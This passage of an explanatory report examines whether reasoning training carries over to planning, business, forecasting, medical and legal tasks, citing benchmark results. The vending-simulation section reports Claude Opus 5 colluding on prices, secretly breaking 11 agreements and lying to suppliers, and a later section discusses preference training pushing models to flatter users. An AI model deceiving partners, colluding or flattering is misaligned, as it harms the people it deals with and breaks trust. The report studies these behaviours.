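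Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model, his own instructions or a difference in taste. His instructions can explain only part of the problem, because he had asked for something fun from the start and received a course with tests. The model did review its work, unlike the models in *R²-Write*, which mostly didn't. Its critic agents went over every word and caught factual errors, but they didn't correct the dullness. Since the model could write a livelier version within minutes of being told to, its main weakness on this project was failing to recognize that the first attempt wasn't good. This was one project with one user, and another teacher might have been happy with the tests.

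## Planning, business strategy and forecasting

Some work that calls for judgment, unlike story writing, can eventually be checked against results, because a shop makes or loses money and a predicted event happens or doesn't. Reasoning models have made their clearest progress on formal planning puzzles, where a program can check every step, and reasoning training is the most likely cause. The best AI forecasting systems are now roughly as accurate as top human forecasters, but much of that comes from newer models, web search, repeated forecasts and training on forecasting. The main studies do not isolate the contribution of math and code training. The evidence about running a business is even weaker.

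### Planning puzzles

Computer scientists use "planning" narrowly, to mean finding a sequence of permitted actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In Blocksworld, the standard example, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. A program can check whether each move in the plan is allowed and whether the last one reaches the goal.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested o1-preview on PlanBench, a benchmark they had developed in 2022, within a week of the model's release. The benchmark's main test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. o1-preview solved 97.8% of them, compared with 62.6% for Llama 3.1 405B, the best model without reasoning training, and 35.5% for GPT-4o.

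Valmeekam and colleagues also gave the models the same problems in a reworded form called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the familiar words but keeps the logic. A solver that works purely from the stated rules should do equally well on both versions. o1-preview's score fell to 52.8%, and to 37.3% when the names were random strings. Part of its skill evidently depended on familiar wording, but it had also gained some more general ability, since no earlier model had reached 5% on the reworded problems.

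The model also did poorly on larger problems, solving 23.6% of the 110 that needed at least 20 moves. When the goal was impossible, it correctly identified it as impossible in 27% of cases and wrote a full plan in 54%. Ordinary problems took it an average of 40 seconds each and cost about $42 per hundred, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

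Newer models have overcome most of these weaknesses, though not the cost. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools. The table shows how many problems each model solved, including results from a later revision of the study.

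| Solver | Standard wording | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | none |

On the standard wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. Disguising the wording also lowered performance less from one reasoning model to the next.

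In its chain of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro often worked out which puzzle lay behind the random names, for example recognising the box-pushing game Sokoban from its rules. It did this in four of the eight domains and never in the other four. Disguising the puzzles lowered the number it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 where it recognised the puzzle and from 141 to 134 where it didn't. This is evidence against memory of old puzzles as an explanation for its performance on the disguised problems, because a model that relied on recognition should have lost more problems in the domains it failed to recognise.

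PlanBench has become easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without help on four of its datasets, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 75%, with large differences between tasks.

Corrêa and colleagues think that OpenAI's training on reasoning problems probably explains the leap from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. But the gain may not have transferred from mathematics, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 on planning puzzles directly. A program can generate and check such puzzles in unlimited numbers, which makes them an obvious addition to RLVR, and OpenAI keeps the contents of its training secret. R1 provides better evidence about transfer, because DeepSeek did not list planning among the kinds of problems it used to train the model. R1 still solved 157 of the 360 planning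 problems, far more than GPT-4.1. This is some of the best evidence that training on checkable problems in other subjects helps with planning, although some of R1's logic problems may have resembled planning puzzles, and Corrêa and colleagues did not test V3 for comparison.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. It is therefore impossible to tell from these scores how much of the gain came from longer thinking and how much from better reasoning.

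*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that, even within planning, models fine-tuned to do well in one domain may not do well in another. Business strategy is also much less clearly defined than a Blocksworld problem, since a company has no complete list of permitted moves and doesn't know exactly what each one will do.

### Simulated and real shops

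Andon Labs, an AI safety company, built Vending-Bench 2 to test whether a model can run a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the model starts with $500, owes a fee of $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses the fee for ten days. It looks for products online, negotiates with suppliers by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

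A Vending-Bench 2 run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Only about 69,000 tokens of this history fit in the model's context at once, and the system trims the rest, so the model has to keep notes. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or don't deliver what they promised. Orders arrive late, and customers ask for refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs for each model in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

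A model's final bank balance doesn't show which decisions produced it. A model that overpaid a supplier in February can end the year with the same balance as one that forgot to restock in July. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy could earn about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 in the year, so a model can stay solvent with a mediocre strategy.

In July 2026 Andon Labs published results from a competitive version of its vending simulation. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is less than a fifth of Andon Labs' estimate for a good strategy, but that estimate was for a machine without these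 rivals, and price competition would reduce any operator's profit.

The tactics Claude Opus 5 used to win complicate any claim that it has good business judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 went further, agreeing to fix prices while secretly cutting its own, and *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements. It also lied to suppliers. These tactics were profitable in the simulation, but a real shop owner would have to consider lawsuits, lost suppliers and US law, which prohibits price-fixing. The balance measures profit under the simulation's rules, and a developer who used it as a training reward would reinforce lying as well as arithmetic.

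The contest also does not show what reasoning training added. The three models come from three companies and differ in size, pretraining, practice at using tools, and whatever mathematics and code they trained on. The ranking therefore does not show whether a model did better because it reasons better or because it has more practice at acting through tools over many steps.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model help run a real shop by looking for suppliers, answering customers, setting prices and managing stock. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) says the model could handle each of these tasks, but the first phase lost money through an accumulation of mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit. The second phase went better, but Anthropic had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles at the same time, so nobody can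 say how much of the improvement came from the model, let alone from its training on mathematics.

Devising a business is more open-ended than running one. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick had Claude Fable 5.2 devise a business and rated its work at the level of a team of MBAs. Mollick is an experienced teacher of entrepreneurship, but nobody ran the business, so his rating doesn't show whether it would have attracted customers.

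### How events grade a forecast

A forecast calls for judgment when someone makes it and becomes checkable later. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Suppose a model gives two events an 80% chance each, and only the first happens. Its forecasts score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.34. A forecaster who knew nothing about either event and said 50% both times would have done better, with a score of 0.25.

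Over many questions, a forecaster scores best by stating the true probability. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while 50% scores 0.25 and 100% scores 0.30 (lower is better). This scoring rule rewards calibration, which means that about seven in ten of the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen.

The standard reward in mathematics gives full marks for a right answer whether the model was certain or guessing. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that RLVR can therefore make a model's calibration worse even while its accuracy improves. Training on mathematics might improve the reasoning behind a forecast but make the final probability too extreme. Developers can try to avoid this by adding a Brier term to the reward. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, say this has improved both accuracy and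 calibration in experiments.

### Models, the public and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks models and people to forecast future events. Half the score comes from "market" questions, taken from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half from "dataset" questions, which a program writes from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The strongest human comparison group is the superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records.

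In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model had 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The median public forecast ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier, when it was ahead of every model.

More than a year after o1-preview's release, the best model in the Institute's sample was still GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, measures a year of progress by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which scored 0.117, with xAI's Grok 4.20, which scored 0.102. GPT-4.5 had already done about as well as Grok. Small differences between the two updates mean little, but the scores suggest that pretraining on more data, or with a larger network, can improve forecasts as much as that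 year of progress did.

By July 2026 the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above them on market questions. These questions often concern one-off events, so answering them takes more judgment than extending a series of economic statistics.

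The benchmark now uses the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always forecasting 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. In July, the forecasting company Lightning Rod reported scores of 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for its own small model, Foresight-v3, in *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. These correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.094 and 0.104.

However, parity on ForecastBench is less solid than it sounds. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of newer questions. *The copier line*, a critique from August 2026, notes that the human score rests on only 57 resolved market questions, along with 521 dataset questions, and that no AI entry clearly beats the market price supplied with each market question. A system could do well on the market half of the test by mostly copying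 human traders' forecasts. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, objects that the questions resolved so far lean towards short horizons and dataset questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but the Institute also thinks dataset questions may favour models.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares a team of ten professional forecasters each season with the ten best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores, where zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the bots did worse.

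| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Individual professionals still have an edge, with four of the ten finishing above every bot. The early rows are more relevant to transfer, because the bots gained no ground on the professionals in the three quarters after o1-preview's release. The arrival of reasoning models clearly did not close the gap by itself, but the margins of error are around ten points and the questions change every season, so the results do not prove that reasoning was useless.

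### Search, newer models and repeated forecasts

Most of the leading forecasters are systems built around a language model. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters the results and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and chooses a final probability. This system has better reasoning, better information and much more computing than a bare model from 2024, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of better reasoning.

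*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, tries to estimate how much each part of a forecasting bot contributes to its performance. In the first four tournaments, the choice of model mattered most, and simple bots that queried a current frontier model once could finish in the top five. In autumn 2025, the software around the model added 5 to 11 points a question for the five best bots. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good software added roughly as much as nine months of model progress. In another team's live test, removing search made the Brier score (lower is better) 3.6 times as large.

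Prizewinning bots also called a language model more often. In a survey of 39 bot makers, prizewinners used a median of about 28 calls per question, and the others used seven. The winners may also have been more skilled or more careful, so the extra calls may not explain the whole difference. There is better evidence for statistically correcting a bot's forecasts after it makes them. The correction uses past results to move the bot's probabilities towards the frequencies that occurred, and it improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

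The monthly gain of 0.9 points from better models still combines several causes. Each new model has usually been trained on more recent text as well as given more reasoning training, and recent knowledge helps by itself. One study in the synthesis found that accuracy on true-or-false news questions fell by 21.5% over four years as a model's training data aged, and search only partly made up for the loss. None of these figures separates how well a model weighs evidence from how much it knows.

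A chain of thought may also help less here than in mathematics. In *Automated Oracle*, accelxr suggests that forecasting may be more like matching a situation against many similar ones than following a series of steps, or that having the right information may matter more than reasoning about it. Telling a model to break down the problem and weigh the evidence has worked less well than asking it how often something would happen in 100 similar cases. But this evidence is about prompts, and a model trained to reason might learn to think of similar cases without being told to.

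### Training on questions that events have answered

Developers can score forecasts against actual outcomes and use the scores as a reward. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, where people trade on the outcomes of events. For each question, they chose a date before it closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote its reasoning and a probability, and the reward was the negative of its Brier score. They later added 100,000 software-generated questions.

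The starting model had 14 billion parameters and had learned to reason by imitating R1's solutions. It was trained on the questions in chronological order and on each only once, because it began to memorise the outcomes when questions were repeated.

GRPO caused problems because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between small and large errors. Suppose four forecasts give an event a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance, and it happens. The best forecast gets an advantage of +1.14. If the forecasts are instead 90%, 92%, 94% and 96%, the best gets +1.20, despite being barely better than the others. Training therefore pushes the model as strongly from 90% to 96% as from 20% to 80%. When a confident forecast turns out badly wrong, the division also shrinks the penalty that should discourage overconfidence.

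Without safeguards, the model trained with GRPO placed 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division reduced the share to 7.9%, but the model sometimes switched languages or wrote gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues penalized both. Their most accurate system combined seven forecasts for each question and used ReMax, a different algorithm that also leaves out the division. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

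| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained system closed 39% of the gap between the starting model and the market. Training with ReMax on the original 10,000 questions produced a score of 0.199, accounting for 0.016 of the 0.025-point improvement. The rest came from the generated questions and from combining forecasts, but the share from each is unknown.

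This gain cannot have transferred from mathematics, because the new training consisted of forecasting questions. With this direct practice, the small model also beat o1, which was probably ten to a hundred times larger and had extensive reasoning training. Forecasting practice could therefore still add a lot beyond whatever o1 had carried over from mathematics and code.

Larger models also benefit. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved the Brier score of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model beat a Qwen model seven times its size. The forecasting company Mantic describes training OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. According to the Metaculus synthesis, this raised the model's score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Gemini 3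 Pro.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that training added about 7 points when Mantic gave the model research material with each question, but only 3 when it didn't. Training seems to have taught the model mainly to use evidence.

Afifi and colleagues included the search for evidence in training. Their model, a version of Qwen3.5 that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, could search the web and read pages before answering, but filters blocked anything published after the forecast date. They trained it once on 2,113 Polymarket questions, without showing it the market price, and then gave it the same test as several frontier models from late 2025 and 2026. Its Brier score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. Its calibration error fell by 31%, and its attempted searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

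Afifi and colleagues describe this as finishing ahead of the frontier, but every model scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The test excluded questions that traders considered nearly settled, which made it hard, though the traders scored 0.189. When the models could see the market price, their scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215. Hiding the price worsened the frontier models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 points, several times any training effect measured in the study. In this test, at least, access to other people's judgment mattered much more than any difference in reasoning.

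The answers to past questions may also have leaked into a model's training data or search results. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this risk by training on about 2,000 new questions a day and updating the model after the events resolve. Its first results show that predictions can improve over time, but feedback takes days or weeks instead of seconds. *OpenForecaster* trains on questions drawn from news stories, and the answers are names or phrases instead of probabilities. A small language model checks whether each answer matches what happened, and manual checks found its judgments correct at least 95% of the time.

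It is unclear whether such training teaches judgment or mainly corrects overconfidence. Xu et al. recommend comparing it with a separate statistical correction, using the same data, model and compute. Metaculus got an improvement of 0.016 from correction alone, well over half of Turtel and colleagues' 0.025, though the bots and questions were different. If correction explained most of the benefit, the training would be improving the calibration of the models' probabilities without much improving their judgment about events.

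A direct test of transfer would compare two copies of a pretrained model, only one of them trained further on mathematics and code, using the same search results and statistical correction for both. None of these forecasting studies does that. Corrêa and colleagues' planning results make some benefit plausible, particularly for questions that depend on a long chain of conditions, but GPT-4.5's lead in October 2025 is a reason to expect only a modest benefit.

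Strategy also needs conditional forecasts, which these benchmarks mostly lack. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and asks how far this success will extend to conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A company deciding whether to enter a market needs to know what would happen if it did and if it didn't. It will see only one of those outcomes, so even with a perfect record of events it could check only one of the two forecasts.

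## Professional advice in medicine and law

Reasoning models have done better than older models, and often better than professionals, when doctors and other experts graded their work. The gains extend to tasks that call for judgment, such as deciding how to treat a patient, where OpenAI's o1-preview scored more than twice as high as GPT-4. But nearly all the studies compare finished products, which differ in age, size, other training and time spent thinking, so they cannot isolate the effect of RLVR. Scores also drop when a task is long, requires specialist software or leaves out part of the context.

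### Diagnosis and case management

A diagnosis usually has a right answer, which later tests may confirm. Managing a case means deciding what to do next for a patient, and good doctors can disagree about it. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave o1-preview both kinds of problem and had physicians grade its answers. They compared its scores with those of GPT-4 and physicians from earlier studies of the same cases.

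| Test | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 published case conferences: exact or very close diagnosis | 88.6% | 72.9% | not compared |
| Six unpublished diagnostic cases: median score | 97% | 92% | 74% |
| 20 virtual patients: perfect marks for written reasoning | 98% | 59% | 35% |
| Five management cases: median score | 89% | 42% | 34% |

Two physicians graded the management answers against rubrics that an expert panel had developed. o1-preview scored an estimated 41 points higher than GPT-4 (95% confidence interval 29 to 53). On the unpublished diagnostic cases, its estimated lead was 4 points (95% confidence interval −19 to 28), so the two models may be equally good at them.

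o1-preview improved on GPT-4 more in management than in diagnosis, which is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning training helped only where answers are definite. Part of the difference comes from the starting scores, since GPT-4 had only 8 points left to gain on the diagnostic cases. By median score, o1-preview closed 63% of the remaining gap on the diagnostic cases and 81% on the management cases. That is still a large gain in judgment, but it rests on five cases, and longer answers may have inflated it because they have more chances to mention each rubric item.

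Comparing o1-preview with GPT-4 is a poor way to isolate the effect of reasoning, because OpenAI released GPT-4 18 months earlier and GPT-4o in between. Brodeur and colleagues included GPT-4o in a test on 76 real emergency patients, but that test covered only diagnosis. Two physicians rated lists of possible diagnoses without knowing who had written them, and could seldom guess whether the author was a person or a model. The finished version of o1 did better overall than GPT-4o and two experienced doctors. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 named the exact or a very close diagnosis for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the doctors. By admission, its lead over the better doctor had shrunk to less than 3 percentage points.

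Other results were weaker. o1-preview was not significantly better than GPT-4 at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, and only modestly better at estimating the probability of a disease before and after a test. Both results matter for advice because a doctor often has to act on a probability before knowing the diagnosis.

The first version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), called these abilities superhuman, but the journal version dropped the word. It warns that cases clinicians have tidied up for teaching may overstate how well a model would handle messy hospital records, and it calls for trials with real patients.

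### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's HealthBench tests health advice on a much larger scale. It has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that every criterion carries positive or negative points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

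Suppose someone asks about chest pain. The rubric might give 10 points for urging emergency care and 5 for asking whether the pain spreads, and subtract 6 for recommending a drug without asking about other medicines. An answer that urges emergency care and recommends the drug, but asks neither question, would earn 4 of 15 points, or 27%.

The language model GPT-4.1 decides which criteria each answer meets. The Decoder reports that the model's grading agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. The rubrics are more open to dispute. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, objects that people set the points by hand without a clear reason for ranking one criterion above another, and that the criteria aren't tied to the strength of the medical evidence.

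The scores OpenAI published with GPT-5 allow a comparison across two generations of models. GPT-5-main succeeds GPT-4o, and GPT-5-thinking succeeds the reasoning model o3. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 difficult conversations from HealthBench.

| Model | Type | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 41.8 | 7.9 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 59.8 | 31.6 |
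| GPT-5-main | Ordinary | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5-thinking | Reasoning | 67.2 | 46.2 |

The reasoning model led by 9.8 points in the older generation (o1 against GPT-4o) and by 12.9 in the newer one. These leads are much larger than the gains that thinking produces on writing benchmarks. But GPT-5-main also beat o1 by 12.5 points, so OpenAI's other improvements between those two models raised the score by at least as much as o1's reasoning did.

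The HealthBench score that most suggests transfer is from o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI promoted for science, mathematics and coding. OpenAI reports that it scored 37.8, almost 6 points above GPT-4o. But OpenAI has not said how much health material o3-mini was trained on.

Longer answers can score higher on HealthBench, so OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. At that rate, length alone would explain GPT-5-thinking's lead over GPT-5-main only if GPT-5-thinking's answers were more than 2,100 characters longer.

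A newer test, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their work, each with its own physician-written rubric (the design is described in *InclusionMed* (2026)). It deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.6 with answers averaging 2,894 characters. The length penalty lowers that score by 2.6 points to 54.0, compared with an adjusted score of 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The two models were much closer on the original HealthBench, at 55.0 and 51.4.

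Sol's 15.6-point lead on clinicians' questions does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because Sol is a newer model and the Instant model also reasons, at a low effort setting, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) had described GPT-5.5 Instant as about level with the company's Thinking models on a combination of health tests. If so, more reasoning was by then adding little to health advice, at least as OpenAI measures it.

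One possible reason is that OpenAI now works on health advice directly. Its physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers, and their feedback shapes how ChatGPT responds. Developers can also use rubrics as training rewards for health advice. A high score in 2026 could therefore reflect training on health advice rather than transfer from mathematics.

### Law students with and without o1-preview

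In law, the best evidence comes from a randomised trial of people using AI. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025) assigned upper-level law students to work with o1-preview, with Vincent AI, or without AI. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. The six tasks included drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit.

In the journal version, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) report that AI raised productivity significantly in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%. The tools did especially well on the letter and the complaint, which were among the more complex tasks.

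o1-preview also improved the analytical depth of the students' work, which is closer to legal judgment than speed is. Its weakness was accuracy. Vincent AI did not add to the number of hallucinations, meaning invented facts or sources, and o1-preview did not share that advantage. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that combining reasoning with retrieval could bring larger gains than either alone. A lawyer who files a well-argued brief with an invented case in it is worse off than one who files a dull but accurate brief.

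The trial shows that o1-preview helped students, but not that its reasoning training was the cause. Showing that would require another group working with an ordinary model such as GPT-4o. Schwarcz and colleagues note that older AI tools had already made legal work faster, so reasoning training probably contributed little to the speed gains. It is more likely to explain the gains in analytical depth. One of the researchers argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that the important question is whether lawyers with AI outperform lawyers without it. That is the right question for a law firm, but it makes the model's own contribution harder to isolate, because a student can reject a bad suggestion or fail to use a good one.

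GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the six diagnostic cases. Physicians with access to it scored 76%, barely above the 74% for physicians without it.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, tests models on professional projects, including legal work, that they do alone. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 earned roughly 50–55% of the available marks on business and legal tasks, and scored higher only in mathematical computing and environmental work. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that training a small model on math or code barely changed its score on legal questions.

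These results are compatible. Hu and colleagues changed only the model's training and used questions with an answer key. The Berkeley benchmark tests whole products on projects that also require working with files, using software and completing many steps. Practice at coding could improve those skills even if legal reasoning stayed the same. Sun and colleagues suggest that models score well on work close to coding because they have had more training in using tools for it.

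### GDPval's comparisons with professionals

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's product with the human one without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

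On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, the professionals rated GPT-4o's work better than the human's in 12.5% of cases. The figure was 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the human's or better.

The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 is among the strongest signs that reasoning models do better professional work, because experts judged the results and the tasks cover far more than mathematics. But o3 was also newer and had more training in using tools, which matters when the task is to produce a working spreadsheet. Patwardhan and colleagues ran a more controlled test by setting o3 and GPT-5 to low, medium and high reasoning effort, and both models did better work at higher effort. This test isolates the effect of thinking time within each model, but it doesn't show how much reasoning training improves the work when the length of reasoning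 is held equal.

Some of the gap between models came from presentation. GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy and Claude on layout. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting, its win rate rose by 5 points. Experts had been marking it down partly for faults it could detect and fix when prompted.

A modest increase in quality can decide whether a model's work is worth having at all. A professional needed an average of 404 minutes for one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If the reviewer redoes the whole task whenever the model's version is worse, and *w* is the share of tasks on which the model's version is better, the expected time is:

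model's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes

The model takes only a few minutes, so trying it first saves time once *w* exceeds about 27%. GPT-4o fell well short of that threshold and would have slowed professionals down by about 15%. GPT-5 would have made them 1.12 times as fast. These estimates leave out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses. When a second set of experts looked at the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of it "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% "catastrophic". In another 23% of ratings, they preferred GPT-5's version, which shows how much experts differ.

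Newer models have since done much better. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis's current version of the benchmark with an Elo rating of 1,866. Elo ratings rank models against one another, so this figure does not measure how often professionals would prefer Claude's work to a colleague's.

### Why models pass so few of Berkeley's job tasks

In *Agents' Last Exam*, the best combination of model and software, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, fully passed only 24.0% of the tasks. On the hardest group, no combination passed more than 2.6%. The models were newer than those in the original GDPval study, so weaker models cannot explain the lower figure.

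Different pass marks explain much of the gap. In GDPval, a model only has to beat one person's attempt, which may have flaws. Sun and colleagues count a full pass only when the work earns every available mark. A program usually assigns the marks by comparing the work with an expert's reference files. Many tasks also set a requirement, such as a collision-free path for a machine tool, and work that fails it scores zero. On the easiest group of tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex earned an average of 64.7% of the marks but fully passed only 38.1% of the tasks.

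An MIT study shows the same effect within one set of tasks. According to Fortune (2026), models in late 2025 produced work usable without edits on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching a "superior" standard never exceeded 50%.

Sun and colleagues also used longer tasks. Their projects had taken the contributing experts days or weeks, whereas the median GDPval task takes five hours by OpenAI's estimate and 2.34 hours by a later one in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026). Models won less often on the longer GDPval tasks. Berkeley's tasks also require more specialist software. About a third rely mainly on graphical programs, which the agents often avoided by writing their own scripts.

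The choice of tasks also lowers the overall rate. To keep the benchmark useful as models improved, Sun and colleagues included a group of tasks so hard that most agents do not fully pass any of them. The 24% therefore depends on their mix of easy and hard tasks and is not an estimate of how much professional work AI can do.

The benchmark also does not measure open-ended judgment, because it excludes most tasks that require it. Sun and colleagues reject tasks such as "design a role-playing game with monsters", which has no checkable target, but accept reproducing an existing game, because a program can compare the result with the original. The models are failing at long projects whose results can be checked, and developers could in principle train models on such projects with RLVR.

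The failures provide some evidence about transfer from code. GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but it passed only 23.3% of the Berkeley tasks that need no graphical software. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of another agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. They conclude that agents more often lack knowledge of the field than the ability to carry out a plan. This fits the GURU experiments, in which performance on less familiar kinds of problems improved mainly through direct training.

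### Agreement, missing facts and knowing when not to answer

An adviser can reason well and still fail a client by endorsing a bad plan, not asking for a crucial fact, or answering a question that nobody could answer from the information given. Most of the benchmarks above measure these faults only indirectly.

Preference training tends to make a model agree with the user, because people may rate an answer more highly when it supports their opinion. A program that checks a mathematical result gives no credit for agreement, so RLVR might make a model more willing to contradict its user. But the program does not penalise flattery about a business plan either, and a reasoning model usually goes through preference training as well. To separate the two effects, researchers could take one model before and after RLVR, ask for advice with and without a mistaken opinion from the client, and count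 how often the opinion changed the advice. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 would not separate them, because their preference training may differ as much as their reasoning.

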